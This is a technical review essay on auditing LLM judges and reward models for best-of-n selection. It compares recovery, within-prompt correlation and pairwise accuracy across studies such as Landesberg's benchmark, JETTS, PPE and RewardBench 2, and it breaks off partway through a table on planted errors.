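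Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias. A diagnostic test may look accurate in a study that compares very ill patients with healthy volunteers, then do worse in a clinic where many patients have early or mild disease. Suppose a test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. In a study where 80% of the tumours are advanced, it detects 86% of them. In a screening programme where 80% are early, it detects 59%. The study measured the test's performance correctly, but on the wrong mixture of patients for predicting how it would do in screening.

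These precedents are limited evidence about best-of-n selection. The work of Deutsch and colleagues and *Tangled up in BLEU* both concern the ranking of systems, where averaging over many outputs should make the evaluator's task easier. Evaluators do badly on close comparisons even there, which is a reason to expect trouble with single answers, but only an audit of selection can measure how much.

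### Five judges and a simple prediction

A single judge could be an exception, so Landesberg tested five on a shared sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Global correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
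| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

Every judge's correlation is higher globally than within prompts, but the practical importance of this gap varies a great deal between judges. GPT-5.2 captured more than two-thirds of the possible gain, and stronger models have appeared since.

The table also supports global correlation, which ranks the five judges in the same order as recovery does, whereas within-prompt correlation puts GPT-4.1 mini ahead of Claude Sonnet 4. A developer who only wanted the best of these judges could have used global correlation to choose it. But five judges are too few to establish a rule, and the comparison works only because they all scored the same material. It can fail badly across different sets. The judge in the main benchmark has a global correlation of 0.82 when the set includes the unhelpful system, well above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.59 in this table,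 but on similar answers it recovers less than half as much as Claude Sonnet 4 does.

Recovery is also close to the within-prompt correlation in every row, with differences of no more than about six percentage points. Landesberg gives a simple model in which the two are equal. Let the true quality of the $n$ candidates be independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and let the judge's scores be

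$$S_i = \rho\, O_i + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\, Z_i$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal noise. Then $\rho$ is the within-prompt correlation, and the scores themselves also follow a standard normal distribution. The argument takes four steps:

1. A candidate with score $s$ has an expected quality of $\rho s$.
2. The judge picks the candidate with the highest score, so the expected quality of its pick is $\rho \, \mathbb{E}[\max_i S_i]$.
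3. Scores and qualities have the same distribution, so $\mathbb{E}[\max_i S_i] = \mathbb{E}[\max_i O_i]$.
4. A random pick has an expected quality of zero, so recovery is

$$\frac{\rho\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i O_i]}{\mathbb{E}[\max_i O_i]} = \rho$$

Recovery does not depend on the size of the pool. The best of four candidates is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and a judge with $\rho = 0.27$ picks one that is on average 0.28 above it. With sixteen candidates, the figures are 1.77 and 0.48. The user gains more from the larger pool, but recovery is 27% in both cases.

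For the main benchmark, the model predicts 27% recovery, but the actual figure is 21.0%. Landesberg attributes the shortfall to ties and departures from the model's assumptions, such as noise that varies with answer quality. The model does well as a rule of thumb, given how much it leaves out.

### How much within-prompt correlation is enough

Landesberg also publishes thresholds for the within-prompt correlation a judge needs in best-of-4 selection. These look convenient for a developer deciding whether a judge is good enough.

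| Target recovery | Landesberg's threshold | Prediction of the normal model |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The lowest threshold conflicts with Landesberg's own results. If a correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery, the judge in the main benchmark, with 0.27, should have easily exceeded 25%, but it recovered 21.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also with 0.27, recovered 23.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B, with 0.23, recovered 18.6%. The threshold for 50% also seems somewhat lenient, because GPT-4.1 mini had a correlation of 0.47 and recovered 43.6%. At the upper end, the thresholds nearly match the normal model, and GPT-5.2's result fits both.

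Landesberg's summary advises that selection becomes worthwhile in practice at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. The two judges nearest to that value recovered a little under half of the possible gain, so the advice is reasonable if that much gain justifies the cost of running the judge. But a developer with a matched audit hardly needs the thresholds, because they can use the same data that give the within-prompt correlation to calculate directly how much of the possible gain the judge recovers.

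### Whose verdicts the labels are

The origin of the labels in the main benchmark is less clear than it should be. In the earlier study, Landesberg and Narayan took their reference labels from the August 2025 version of GPT-5 and used the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, with identical instructions for both. The 2026 paper uses the same five systems but names GPT-5 as the judge. If Landesberg kept the earlier labels, then GPT-5 produced both the judgments and the labels they are checked against.

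GPT-5 may have scored the answers again, in which case the benchmark measures how far GPT-5 agrees with itself. Or the judge may still have been GPT-4.1 nano, and the paper misnames it. Some of Landesberg's other results support this second explanation. Measured against labels from GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 nano had a global correlation of 0.49 and a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, almost the same as in the main benchmark, though its recovery was only 2%. GPT-5 recovered 79.8% in a separate test on 40 prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the main benchmark's 21.0%. Landesberg may also have collected new labels for the later paper, in which case neither explanation applies.

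The variance split and the effect of a bad candidate follow from arithmetic, so they hold whichever model was the judge, but the 21.0% depends on the judge. If the judge was GPT-4.1 nano, the figure describes a small, cheap model and is little evidence of what a leading model can do. If GPT-5 produced the labels, the benchmark doesn't show whether people would prefer the same answers.

Noise in the labels could also make the judge look worse than it is. In the 2025 study, GPT-5 scored each answer only once, with a setting that lets its scores vary from run to run. This variation matters little for the large differences between prompts but more for the small ones between similar answers. If half of the within-prompt variance in the labels were noise, even a judge that scored every answer exactly at its true quality would have a within-prompt correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5} = 0.71$ with the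 labels, and a recovery of 71% under the normal model.

The main benchmark also differs from the most common form of best-of-n selection, in which one model writes all the candidates. Landesberg tested that form in a pilot with only 24 prompts, and recovery was 2.2% despite a global correlation of 0.70.

Recovery ranged from 2% to almost 80% across these tests, so no published figure reliably predicts recovery in a particular deployment. A developer who needs an estimate has to measure it, which takes a moderate number of labels. Landesberg used labels for a random 10% of the prompts (about 500, with four labels each), together with the judge's scores for all of them, and estimated recovery at 23.2%, with a 95% interval from 17.3% to 29.1%. That is precise enough to distinguish a judge that recovers about a fifth of the possible gain from one that recovers two-thirds.

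## The case for testing judges on widely separated pairs

A judge that picks the worse of two nearly equal answers does little harm. From this, Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that the usual checks of pairwise judges give too much weight to close pairs, where mistakes are also normal, and may therefore steer developers away from judges that would rank texts well. If they are right, an auditor learns most from widely separated pairs, and a matched audit of similar answers may contain few of them.

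### What a flipped verdict reveals

Their argument starts from the Bradley–Terry model, which can turn a collection of pairwise verdicts into a ranking as well as train reward models. Each item $i$ has a strength $\theta_i$ in place of a reward, so the chance that it beats $j$ is $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1 + e^{-\Delta})$, where $\Delta = \theta_i - \theta_j$ is the gap between them. A program fits the strengths by maximising the log-likelihood, which is the sum of the logarithms of the verdicts' probabilities. If $i$ is the stronger item, a verdict for $i$ adds $\log \sigma(\Delta)$ to the sum and a verdict for $j$ adds $\log \sigma(-\Delta)$. Flipping the verdict therefore changes the log-likelihood by

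$$\log \sigma(\Delta) - \log \sigma(-\Delta) = \log \frac{1 + e^{\Delta}}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \log e^{\Delta} = \Delta$$

| Gap $\Delta$ | Chance that the stronger item wins | How many times likelier the correct verdict is |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 148 |

A verdict for the weaker item is strong evidence that the judge is wrong when the gap is 5. We learn little about the judge from the same verdict at a gap of 0.1, because it is almost as likely as a verdict for the stronger item. But common checks, such as how often the judge agrees with people or keeps its verdict when the answers are swapped, count each as one error.

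Testing judges on widely separated pairs is compatible with the approach in *Inclusion Arena* (2025), though the two seem to conflict. The paper describes a platform that ranks models by pairwise comparisons and favours matches between models of similar ability, because the outcome of a lopsided match is largely predictable. In the Bradley–Terry model, the information one comparison gives about the gap $\Delta$ between two items is $\sigma(\Delta)(1 - \sigma(\Delta))$, which falls from 0.25 for equal items to 0.045 at a gap of 3. The platform takes the verdicts as given and uses them to learn about the models, whereas an auditor already knows which item is better and wants to learn about the judge.

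### Why errors on widely separated pairs distort a ranking

A surprising error does not necessarily do much damage to a ranking. If every item is compared with every other item once, the Bradley–Terry ranking is the order of their wins, so any flipped verdict moves one win from one item to another, however far apart they are. Brocai and Becker revised this part of their argument after Mayumi Ohta pointed out a flaw. They now argue that errors on close pairs average out, while errors on widely separated pairs pull strong and weak items towards the middle of the scale.

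A simple model shows how this works. Suppose many texts are spread evenly over a quality scale from 0 to 1, and the judge compares every pair. Let $a(g)$ be the chance that it is right about two texts with a gap of $g$. A text of quality $x$ then wins an expected share of its comparisons equal to

$$w(x) = \int_0^x a(x - y)\,dy + \int_x^1 \left[1 - a(y - x)\right] dy, \qquad w'(x) = a(x) + a(1 - x) - 1$$

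The slope $w'(x)$ measures how many extra wins a slightly better text gets. Half of all pairs have a gap below about 0.29, so a judge that guesses on that half and is always right on the other half is 75% accurate. For this judge, the slope is 1 in the middle of the scale and 0.5 near the ends. Better texts therefore always get more wins on average, and with enough texts the ranking is almost right.

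Now suppose the judge is perfect on pairs less than 0.29 apart and guesses on pairs farther apart. Its accuracy is still 75%, but its slope is zero for texts between 0.29 and 0.71. About 41% of the texts therefore get the same expected number of wins, even though the judge always orders neighbouring texts correctly.

### Equal agreement, different rankings

Brocai and Becker show the same effect in a simulation. They drew item strengths from a normal distribution and generated "human" verdicts with Bradley–Terry probabilities. They then created judges that agreed with exactly 60% of those verdicts and differed only in which pairs they disagreed on. Some judges disagreed equally often whatever the gap in strength between the two items, while others concentrated their disagreements on widely separated pairs. The more a judge's disagreements were concentrated on those pairs, the worse its ranking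 matched the true one.

The effect persisted when the simulated human was more reliable than the Bradley–Terry model implies, and it grew when the strengths were spread evenly, which produces fewer close pairs. It shrank when judges guessed on close pairs instead of actively disagreeing. It also shrank as agreement rose, because all the judges then approached a perfect ranking. This last result matters in practice because a judge that agrees with people only 60% of the time is a poor one. The simulation proves that judges with equal agreement can produce very different rankings, but the difference is likely to be smaller among good judges.

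### Six judges on school texts

The experiments with real judges used two collections of texts that people had already assessed. CLEAR contains excerpts from school reading, which teachers had compared in pairs to say which was easier to understand. ASAP 2.0 contains student essays graded from 1 to 6. Brocai and Becker took 200 texts from each and had six small models judge pairs in both orders, counting conflicting verdicts as a tie.

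In the table, "close" is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same text both times, among the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in human ratings. "Wide" is the same share for the quarter with the largest gaps. "Ranking" is the Spearman rank correlation between the judge's ranking and the human one.

| Judge | CLEAR: close | CLEAR: wide | CLEAR: ranking | ASAP: close | ASAP: wide | ASAP: ranking |
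|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 | 74% | 85% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 | 62% | 84% | 0.67 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% | 92% | 0.76 | 65% | 94% | 0.73 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% | 97% | 0.79 | 77% | 94% | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.68 | 19% | 53% | 0.67 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.83 | 78% | 95% | 0.74 |

The most striking case is Gemma 3 4B, which ranked texts on CLEAR almost as well as GPT-5.4 nano despite a strong position bias. When the two texts in a pair were swapped, Gemma kept its verdict for only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Whenever Gemma's two verdicts conflicted, it had chosen the text it saw first, so an auditor checking for position bias would reject it.

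Across 12 data points, one for each judge on each corpus, consistency on widely separated pairs correlated at 0.90 with ranking accuracy, compared with 0.25 for close pairs and 0.56 for all pairs. Only the 0.90 correlation remained statistically significant after a correction for testing several measures.

The contrast is less certain than it appears from these figures. With 12 points, all from the same six judges, a correlation of 0.25 could reflect a true value anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. When calculated separately for each corpus from the table, the correlation for close pairs is 0.03 on CLEAR but 0.83 on ASAP. For widely separated pairs, it is 0.81 on CLEAR and 0.99 on ASAP. Six judges are too few for precise estimates, but on ASAP a developer could have chosen a judge fairly well by its consistency on close pairs. Consistency also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a judge that always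 prefers the longer text is perfectly consistent.

Brocai and Becker also acknowledge that both corpora come from education, so the results may not hold for chatbot answers, and that they chose small judges because larger ones score close to the maximum on these texts. Once every judge is right about nearly all widely separated pairs, those pairs no longer help a developer choose between judges, and Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve. A developer who uses a leading model as the judge may already have reached that point.

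Independent support comes from *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026), which used questions with known answers. A small judge, gpt-oss-20b, compared models' answers without seeing the correct ones. In almost 58% of the answer pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong. On four of the five benchmarks, the resulting ranking ordered only 6–9% of model pairs differently from the ranking by accuracy.

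Keeping only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer gave a similar or better ranking on three benchmarks. On the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the share of misordered model pairs fell from 7.4% to 3.4%. The other pairs were still informative, partly because weaker models more often repeated themselves after their final answer. Remeli and Hardt added such repetition to answers and found that it strongly affected another judge, o3, when both answers were right or both wrong, but had no clear effect when only one was right.

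### Weighing errors in best-of-n selection

These results all concern ranking and do not transfer directly to selection. In a collection of 200 texts, each text can be compared with many others, so even a judge that rarely gives a decisive verdict provides enough evidence to rank them. In a pool of four answers, each can be compared with only three others. If all four are close, a judge like Gemma 3 4B, which contradicts itself on 91% of close pairs, is mostly guessing.

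Errors should still be weighted by how much quality they lose. Suppose three candidates have true quality 0.90, 0.88 and 0.50. Judge A always rejects the worst one but splits its picks evenly between the other two. Judge B picks the best candidate 90% of the time and the worst one otherwise.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Average quality of the pick | 0.89 | 0.86 |
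| Average loss compared with the best candidate | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Recovery | 93% | 71% |

Judge B finds the best answer far more often than Judge A, but its users get worse answers on average. The average loss is the chance of an error multiplied by the average size of an error, or $0.5 \times 0.02 = 0.01$ for Judge A and $0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.04$ for Judge B.

Researchers who study how to choose the best of several simulated designs have standard names for these quantities. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) lists the probability of correct selection, which is top-1 accuracy, and the expected opportunity cost, which is the average loss. It also lists the probability of good selection, which is how often the pick is close enough to the best. If a shortfall of 0.05 is acceptable, Judge A makes a good selection every time and Judge B does so 90% of the time.

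An auditor could also weight pairwise accuracy by the gap in true quality. With $O_i$ and $S_i$ as the reference label and judge's score of candidate $i$, the formula in *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) is

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{i,j:\,O_i > O_j} (O_i - O_j)\,\mathbf{1}[S_i > S_j]}{\sum_{i,j:\,O_i > O_j} (O_i - O_j)}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[S_i > S_j]$ is 1 if the judge orders the pair correctly and 0 otherwise. For the three candidates above, a judge that swaps the top two has a weighted accuracy of 97.5%, because that gap is only 0.02 out of a total of 0.80. A judge that swaps the bottom two has 52.5%, even though it picks the best candidate and costs the user nothing. Weighted accuracy therefore suits ranking better than selection, where the only gap that matters is the one between the best candidate and the pick. Recovery uses exactly that gap, so Landesberg, who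 recommends audits on similar answers, already weighs errors by their cost.

Whether to weight a judge's errors by how much quality they lose depends on what the developer wants. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the same model, with ties counting half. They prove that best-of-n selection with a well-chosen $n$ is optimal by this measure if the reward model seldom misorders typical pairs. However, the same low error rate does not guarantee a small loss in average quality.

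Ranking the two judges by win rate reverses their order. If the model produces answers of quality 0.90, 0.88 and 0.50 equally often, their win rates are 83%, 50% and 17%. Judge A's picks then win 67% of the time and Judge B's 77%. Win rate is a natural goal when people can only say which answer they prefer, because the size of a gap then has no clear meaning. For medical advice or working code, a terrible answer usually does more harm than several slightly inferior ones, so average loss is the better guide.

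### When the pool holds few wide gaps

The main reply to Brocai and Becker is that skill on widely separated pairs helps little if such pairs are rare. Suppose the third candidate is sometimes 0.86 instead of 0.50. Judge A then cannot tell the three apart and picks at random, while Judge B behaves as before.

| Third candidate | Judge A's average loss | Judge B's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.040 |
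| 0.86 | 0.020 | 0.004 |

Judge A is the better choice only if the poor candidate appears in more than about 35% of pools. An audit that uses only pools with the poor candidate, or only pools without it, could lead a developer to choose the wrong judge.

The choice among candidates matters less when they are all close in quality. Even a perfect judge improves on the average quality of a random pick by only 0.02 in the second row, compared with 0.14 in the first. Supporters of Brocai and Becker could say that a developer in that position should not worry much about the judge. But similar systems do not necessarily produce answers of similar quality, since the possible gain in Landesberg's benchmark was 8.5 points. In a related test with pairwise judging, accuracy rose from 66.3% on small gaps to 94.1% on large ones, so even that material, which was chosen to be hard, contained pairs that were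 fairly easy for the judge.

Rare failures are a stronger reason to test widely separated pairs. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are terrible, and the judge rates them above all others but orders every other pair correctly. The judge misorders only about 2% of random pairs. But when it selects the best of several candidates, it picks a terrible answer whenever one is present, which happens for 3.9% of prompts with 4 candidates and 63% with 100.

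A matched audit contains such answers at their natural rate, but a small one can miss them. If one answer in a thousand is of this kind, an audit of 200 prompts with four candidates each has a 45% chance of including none. An auditor can add suspected failures and report the results on them separately, so that they do not inflate the estimate of recovery.

### What would settle the dispute

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) comes closest to testing whether errors should be weighted by their size. It compares several measures of an evaluator's agreement with reality by how well they predict the loss from the evaluator's choices. One of them, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), is the largest true gap among the misordered pairs that include a given candidate, averaged over all candidates.

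In the data from the Conference on Machine Translation, automatic metrics chose a translation system for each subject area. In Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), reward models chose one of 32 answers to questions with checkable solutions. The table gives the median rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between each measure and low loss.

| Measure of agreement | Translation | Best-of-32 on PPE |
|---|---|---|
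| Global correlation | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| Average of within-task correlations | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| MMRV (counts errors by size) | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Pairwise accuracy (counts errors equally) | 0.56 | 0.86 |

Weighting errors by size did not predict the loss better than plain pairwise accuracy. Global correlation came last in both columns, which fits Landesberg's argument. But neither dataset is a fair test of the weighting. PPE labels answers only as right or wrong, so every error that matters has the same size. The translation scores are averages over many passages, so they do not show the size of the gaps between single answers.

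The size of a judge's errors matters for the worst case. Viola shows that a judge that orders 95% of pairs correctly in pools of four could still lose almost 30% of the quality scale on average, because pairwise accuracy counts trivial and disastrous errors equally.

Brocai and Becker are right that an auditor should not treat all errors alike, and Landesberg is right that the answers in actual use determine which errors occur. They would disagree about which kind of test pair a developer should choose if the developer could use only one kind. Researchers could settle that question by having at least 20 judges select from real candidate pools with graded quality labels. They would measure each judge's accuracy on close and widely separated pairs using half of the prompts, then see which accuracy better predicted the judge's average loss on the other half.

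The experiment would need to repeat the comparison for pools with narrow and wide ranges of quality. If accuracy on widely separated pairs predicted the loss better even in narrow pools, Brocai and Becker's advice would extend to selection. If the better predictor changed with the range, developers would have to measure the quality gaps in their own pools before choosing test pairs. The experiment would also need several ratings per answer, because a single rating is often too noisy to show which of two close answers is better.

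## Where the candidates should come from

The way an auditor obtains a pool of answers largely determines how much the answers differ in quality and in what other ways they differ. The auditor can collect answers from several models, sample one model repeatedly, plant errors in good answers, or select pairs that are hard to judge. Each source leaves different clues that a judge can use without assessing an answer's content.

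| Source of candidates | Clues other than quality | Deployment it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Style, length, formatting and other signs of which model wrote the answer | Choosing among different models' answers |
| One model, sampled repeatedly | Mainly length, and formatting where it varies | Best-of-n selection with one model |
| Planted errors | Traces of the edit | Checking for a known kind of error |
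| Pairs chosen to be hard | Depends on how the auditor chose them | Possibly none |

The audit is misleading when it contains clues that are absent in deployment. But if longer answers really are better in deployment, a judge can reasonably prefer them, and a length clue in the audit is not a flaw.

### Signs of authorship in mixed-model pools

Models differ in average quality, answer length, and use of headings and lists. A judge that reacts to length or formatting has a constant bias for or against each model, like the one in the earlier averaging example. This bias cannot affect the choice in a same-model pool, because it is the same for every candidate. In a mixed-model pool, it makes the judge more accurate if it favours the better models and less accurate if it favours the worse ones. Suppose model A gives a better answer than another model to 80% of prompts, and a judge always picks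 A's answer because of its style. The judge is right about 80% of these pairs, but it can only guess when A wrote both answers.

Some of this bias depends on which model the judge was built on. Malik and colleagues had reward models rank eight models' answers to 977 prompts. A reward model tended to rank answers from the model it was built on, or from that model's relatives, higher than other reward models did. The effect was small, but it appeared with both preference datasets they used for training. An auditor who compares many judges can limit this favouritism by including answers from many models. A developer whose product uses a single model avoids it by sampling only that model.

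*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) looked for a similar bias in LLM judges that checked answers based on retrieved documents, and found no overall effect. Three judges checked the same answers, some with induced errors. The model that had written an answer flagged errors in it 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two judges did (95% interval −2.7 to 1.7). The judges had to be compared on the same answers because those written by the model Grok were the hardest for every judge, and such differences in difficulty could otherwise have been mistaken for favouritism.

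### One model, sampled repeatedly

A same-model pool is the natural choice for auditing best-of-n selection with one model. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built such pools for Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the test set that Viola later used. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model with the help of a reward model.) They proceeded as follows:

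1. They took five existing test sets whose answers a program can check, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following.
2. From each test set, four models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each drew their own random sample of up to 500 prompts and answered every prompt 32 times.
3. The program marked each answer right or wrong.
4. They discarded most prompts that a model almost always got right or wrong, and kept about 128 per model and test set.

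This produced 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers, with mistakes that the models made without being told to. The four models' pools are not directly comparable, because the last step keeps prompts that a particular model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, and a stronger model's prompts will tend to be harder.

Sampling candidates from a single model does not remove length as a clue. Frick and colleagues also tested judges on pairs with one right and one wrong answer, and included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer answer. On coding problems, it picked the right answer 31% of the time, so always picking the shorter answer would have been right about 69% of the time. That is more often than all but one of the 15 reward models and prompted judges in the comparison.

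PPE's same-model pools cover tasks with checkable answers. Landesberg's pilot, mentioned earlier, used open-ended requests. Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers to each of 24 Chatbot Arena prompts, GPT-4.1 mini scored them, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference labels. The global correlation was 0.70, but the within-prompt correlation was 0.29. The judge tied 69% of pairs, its top-1 accuracy was 27.4%, and recovery was only 2.2%. The same judge had recovered 43.6% in the five-judge comparison, where the answers came from more than one system. This gap may suggest that same-model pools are far harder, but it doesn't establish that.

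Twenty-four prompts are too few for that conclusion. Landesberg gives no interval for the pilot, but the main benchmark allows a rough estimate. With 5,000 prompts, its interval for recovery was about ±2.2 percentage points. If recovery varies as much from prompt to prompt in the pilot, the interval there is

$$\pm\, 2.2 \times \sqrt{5000/24} \approx \pm\, 32 \text{ points}$$

The true recovery could then be anywhere from about −30% to 34%. That range includes the 21% of the main benchmark and the 29% that the normal model predicts from the within-prompt correlation. It excludes 43.6%, but the labels in that comparison came from a different source. In another of Landesberg's tests, with 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 mini recovered 26.2%, which is within the range. By the same estimate, about 240 prompts would have narrowed the interval to ±10 points.

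### JETTS and the greedy answer

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, ran a much larger test of same-model selection, called JETTS (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling). Eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters answered prompts from eight datasets in mathematics, coding and instruction following, and ten LLM judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters evaluated the answers. For each prompt, a model wrote one "greedy" answer, taking the most probable next token at every step, and nine more with random sampling. The judge chose among the ten, either by comparing every pair in both orders or by rating each answer from 1 to 5.

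A developer who has no judge can simply deliver the greedy answer, and it is often better than a random sample. Zhou and colleagues therefore measure a judge's gain from there, and call the result normalized helpfulness:

$$h = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}{p_{\text{oracle}} - p_{\text{greedy}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{judge}}$ is the average performance of the judge's picks on a dataset, $p_{\text{greedy}}$ that of the greedy answers, and $p_{\text{oracle}}$ that of the best answer in each pool. A judge with $h = 1$ selects perfectly, and one with $h = 0$ does no better than always keeping the greedy answer. If $h$ is negative, users would be better off with the greedy answers.

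Recovery has the same form but starts from a random pick. The difference matters, as the results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K show:

| How the answer is chosen | Correct answers | Recovery | $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 82.1% | 0% | −0.33 |
| By Prometheus-2 7B | 85.2% | 22% | −0.04 |
| Always the greedy answer | 85.7% | 25% | 0 |
| By Skywork-Critic 8B | 88.9% | 47% | 0.30 |
| By majority vote | 90.8% | 61% | 0.48 |
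| By Skywork-Critic 70B | 91.4% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Perfectly | 96.4% | 100% | 1 |

Prometheus-2 7B recovers more than a fifth of the possible gain over random choice, but it lowers the quality of what users receive. Majority vote, which picks the most common final answer without a judge, beats Skywork-Critic 8B. No judge reliably outperformed majority vote on the two mathematics datasets where Zhou and colleagues could calculate it.

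The two scales are easy to convert if the audit also reports $h_{\text{random}}$, the value of $h$ for random choice:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{h - h_{\text{random}}}{1 - h_{\text{random}}}$$

JETTS has $h_{\text{random}} = -0.193$, averaged over all datasets and answering models. Setting $h = 0$ gives a break-even recovery of about 16%, although the true figure differs between datasets. Landesberg's benchmark has no greedy answers, so we can't tell whether a recovery of 21% would have beaten greedy answers there.

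All ten judges beat random choice on average, but four did worse than the greedy answer. The best two were Skywork-Critic 70B, with $h = 0.177$, and SFR-Judge 70B, with 0.171. The best reward model reached 0.113. Judges helped most on instruction following, usually helped on mathematics and usually hurt on coding. On mathematics, judges about a tenth of the size of the answering model made results worse on average. A same-model pool from a small model may therefore overstate how well a judge will select among a much larger model's answers.

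JETTS also tested judges on two related jobs. In the first, the judge chose among partial solutions while the model was still writing them. The judges' results on this job correlated strongly with their results on finished answers, but they trailed a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to assess individual steps. In the second, the judge criticized the model's answer and the model revised it. On average, no judge's criticisms led to results that beat both the greedy answer and ordinary selection.

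### Whether shared style explains the difficulty

Zhou and colleagues compare their JETTS results with RewardBench, where Skywork-Critic 8B scores only about 4 percentage points below Skywork-Critic 70B. On JETTS, the 8B judge has an $h$ of 0.039 and the 70B judge has 0.177. The researchers suggest that the source of the candidates probably contributes to this difference between the benchmarks. RewardBench pairs answers from different models, so a judge can often choose correctly based on formatting and other aspects of style, whereas answers from one model share a style.

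This is a conjecture. JETTS also has different prompts, ten candidates instead of two, and a different measure of success. A rough calculation suggests that the measure alone could explain much of the contrast. In the normal model used earlier for recovery, a judge with within-prompt correlation $\rho$ orders a random pair of candidates correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

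The conversion formula gives recoveries of about 19% and 31% for the two judges' $h$. In the normal model, these correspond to ordering 56% and 60% of pairs correctly, so the judges are again about 4 points apart. A 4-point difference in pairwise accuracy corresponds to about 12 points of recovery close to chance, but only about 3 at 90% accuracy. The calculation is crude, because most JETTS datasets mark answers only right or wrong and the leaderboard averages many different results, but it suggests that the larger judge's advantage in accuracy may not have grown at all.

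RewardBench 2 tried several sources of candidates for the same task, which allows a more direct test of the conjecture. It has 1,865 prompts, with answers from 20 models and some written by people. Each pool contains one right answer and three wrong ones, except in the Ties domain.

| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong answers arise | How the makers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models err by themselves, or follow an instruction to make subtle errors | Two LLMs must agree |
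| Precise instruction following | 160 | Models miss a constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | A program checks the constraint |
| Mathematics | 183 | Models err by themselves | Majority vote, then a person checks every item |
| Safety | 450 | Models comply when they should not, some only after a jailbreak | GPT-4o applies written criteria, then a person checks every item |
| Focus | 495 | Models answer a slightly altered version of the prompt | People check the method instead of each item |
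| Ties | 102 | The makers write them with help from models | People check them |

A Ties prompt has several equally good answers. If the prompt is "Name a colour of the rainbow", for instance, a reward model should score all seven colours above any wrong answer, without scoring one of them much higher than the rest.

For precise instruction following, Malik and colleagues took all four answers to a prompt from the same model. In a mixed-model pool, a weak model's answer might satisfy the prompt's constraint while a strong model's much better answer misses it, and it would be unclear which one a judge should prefer. Using one model keeps the general quality of the answers similar, so the judge should prefer an answer that satisfies the constraint over one that doesn't.

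For factuality, they compared pools from a single model with pools that mixed answers from different models. They found no clear difference in difficulty, and reward models' scores on the versions correlated above 0.85. If shared style were the main reason JETTS is hard, the single-model pools should have been harder.

However, the comparison covers only reward models and one kind of task. It also used only items on which GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed about which answer was accurate, a filter that had removed about 30% of candidate items. The removed items probably included many of the closest calls, where style may matter most. A better test would keep the prompts, pool size, labelling and spread of quality fixed, and change only whether one model or several wrote the answers.

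### What planted errors leave behind

An auditor who plants an error already knows which answer is worse, and can test one kind of mistake at a time. But Frick and colleagues object that forced errors don't look like the ones models make on their own, and that a judge may detect the difference. For example, a model told to insert a false date may leave the rest of the paragraph consistent with the true date. Factuality experiments by Malik and colleagues support this objection: pools were hardest for reward models when all the wrong answers contained natural errors.

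The result also depends on the source of the errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built 2,092 answer pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* from questions with known answers. GPT-4o expanded each correct answer into a few sentences, then wrote a version with one of four flaws: an invented fact, reversed logic, an exaggerated claim or an important omission. A second GPT-4o call rated how subtle the flaw was. If the flaw was too obvious, GPT-4o tried again, up to three times.

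For 200 of these pairs, Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the flawed answers instead. The questions, correct answers and instructions stayed the same, and GPT-4o rated the new flaws as about as subtle as the original ones. Yet all seven LLM judges did worse on every type of flaw.

| Planted flaw | Average fall in accuracy (points) | Rank correlation between the two orders of judges |
|---|---|---|
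| Invented fact | 33 | 1.00 |
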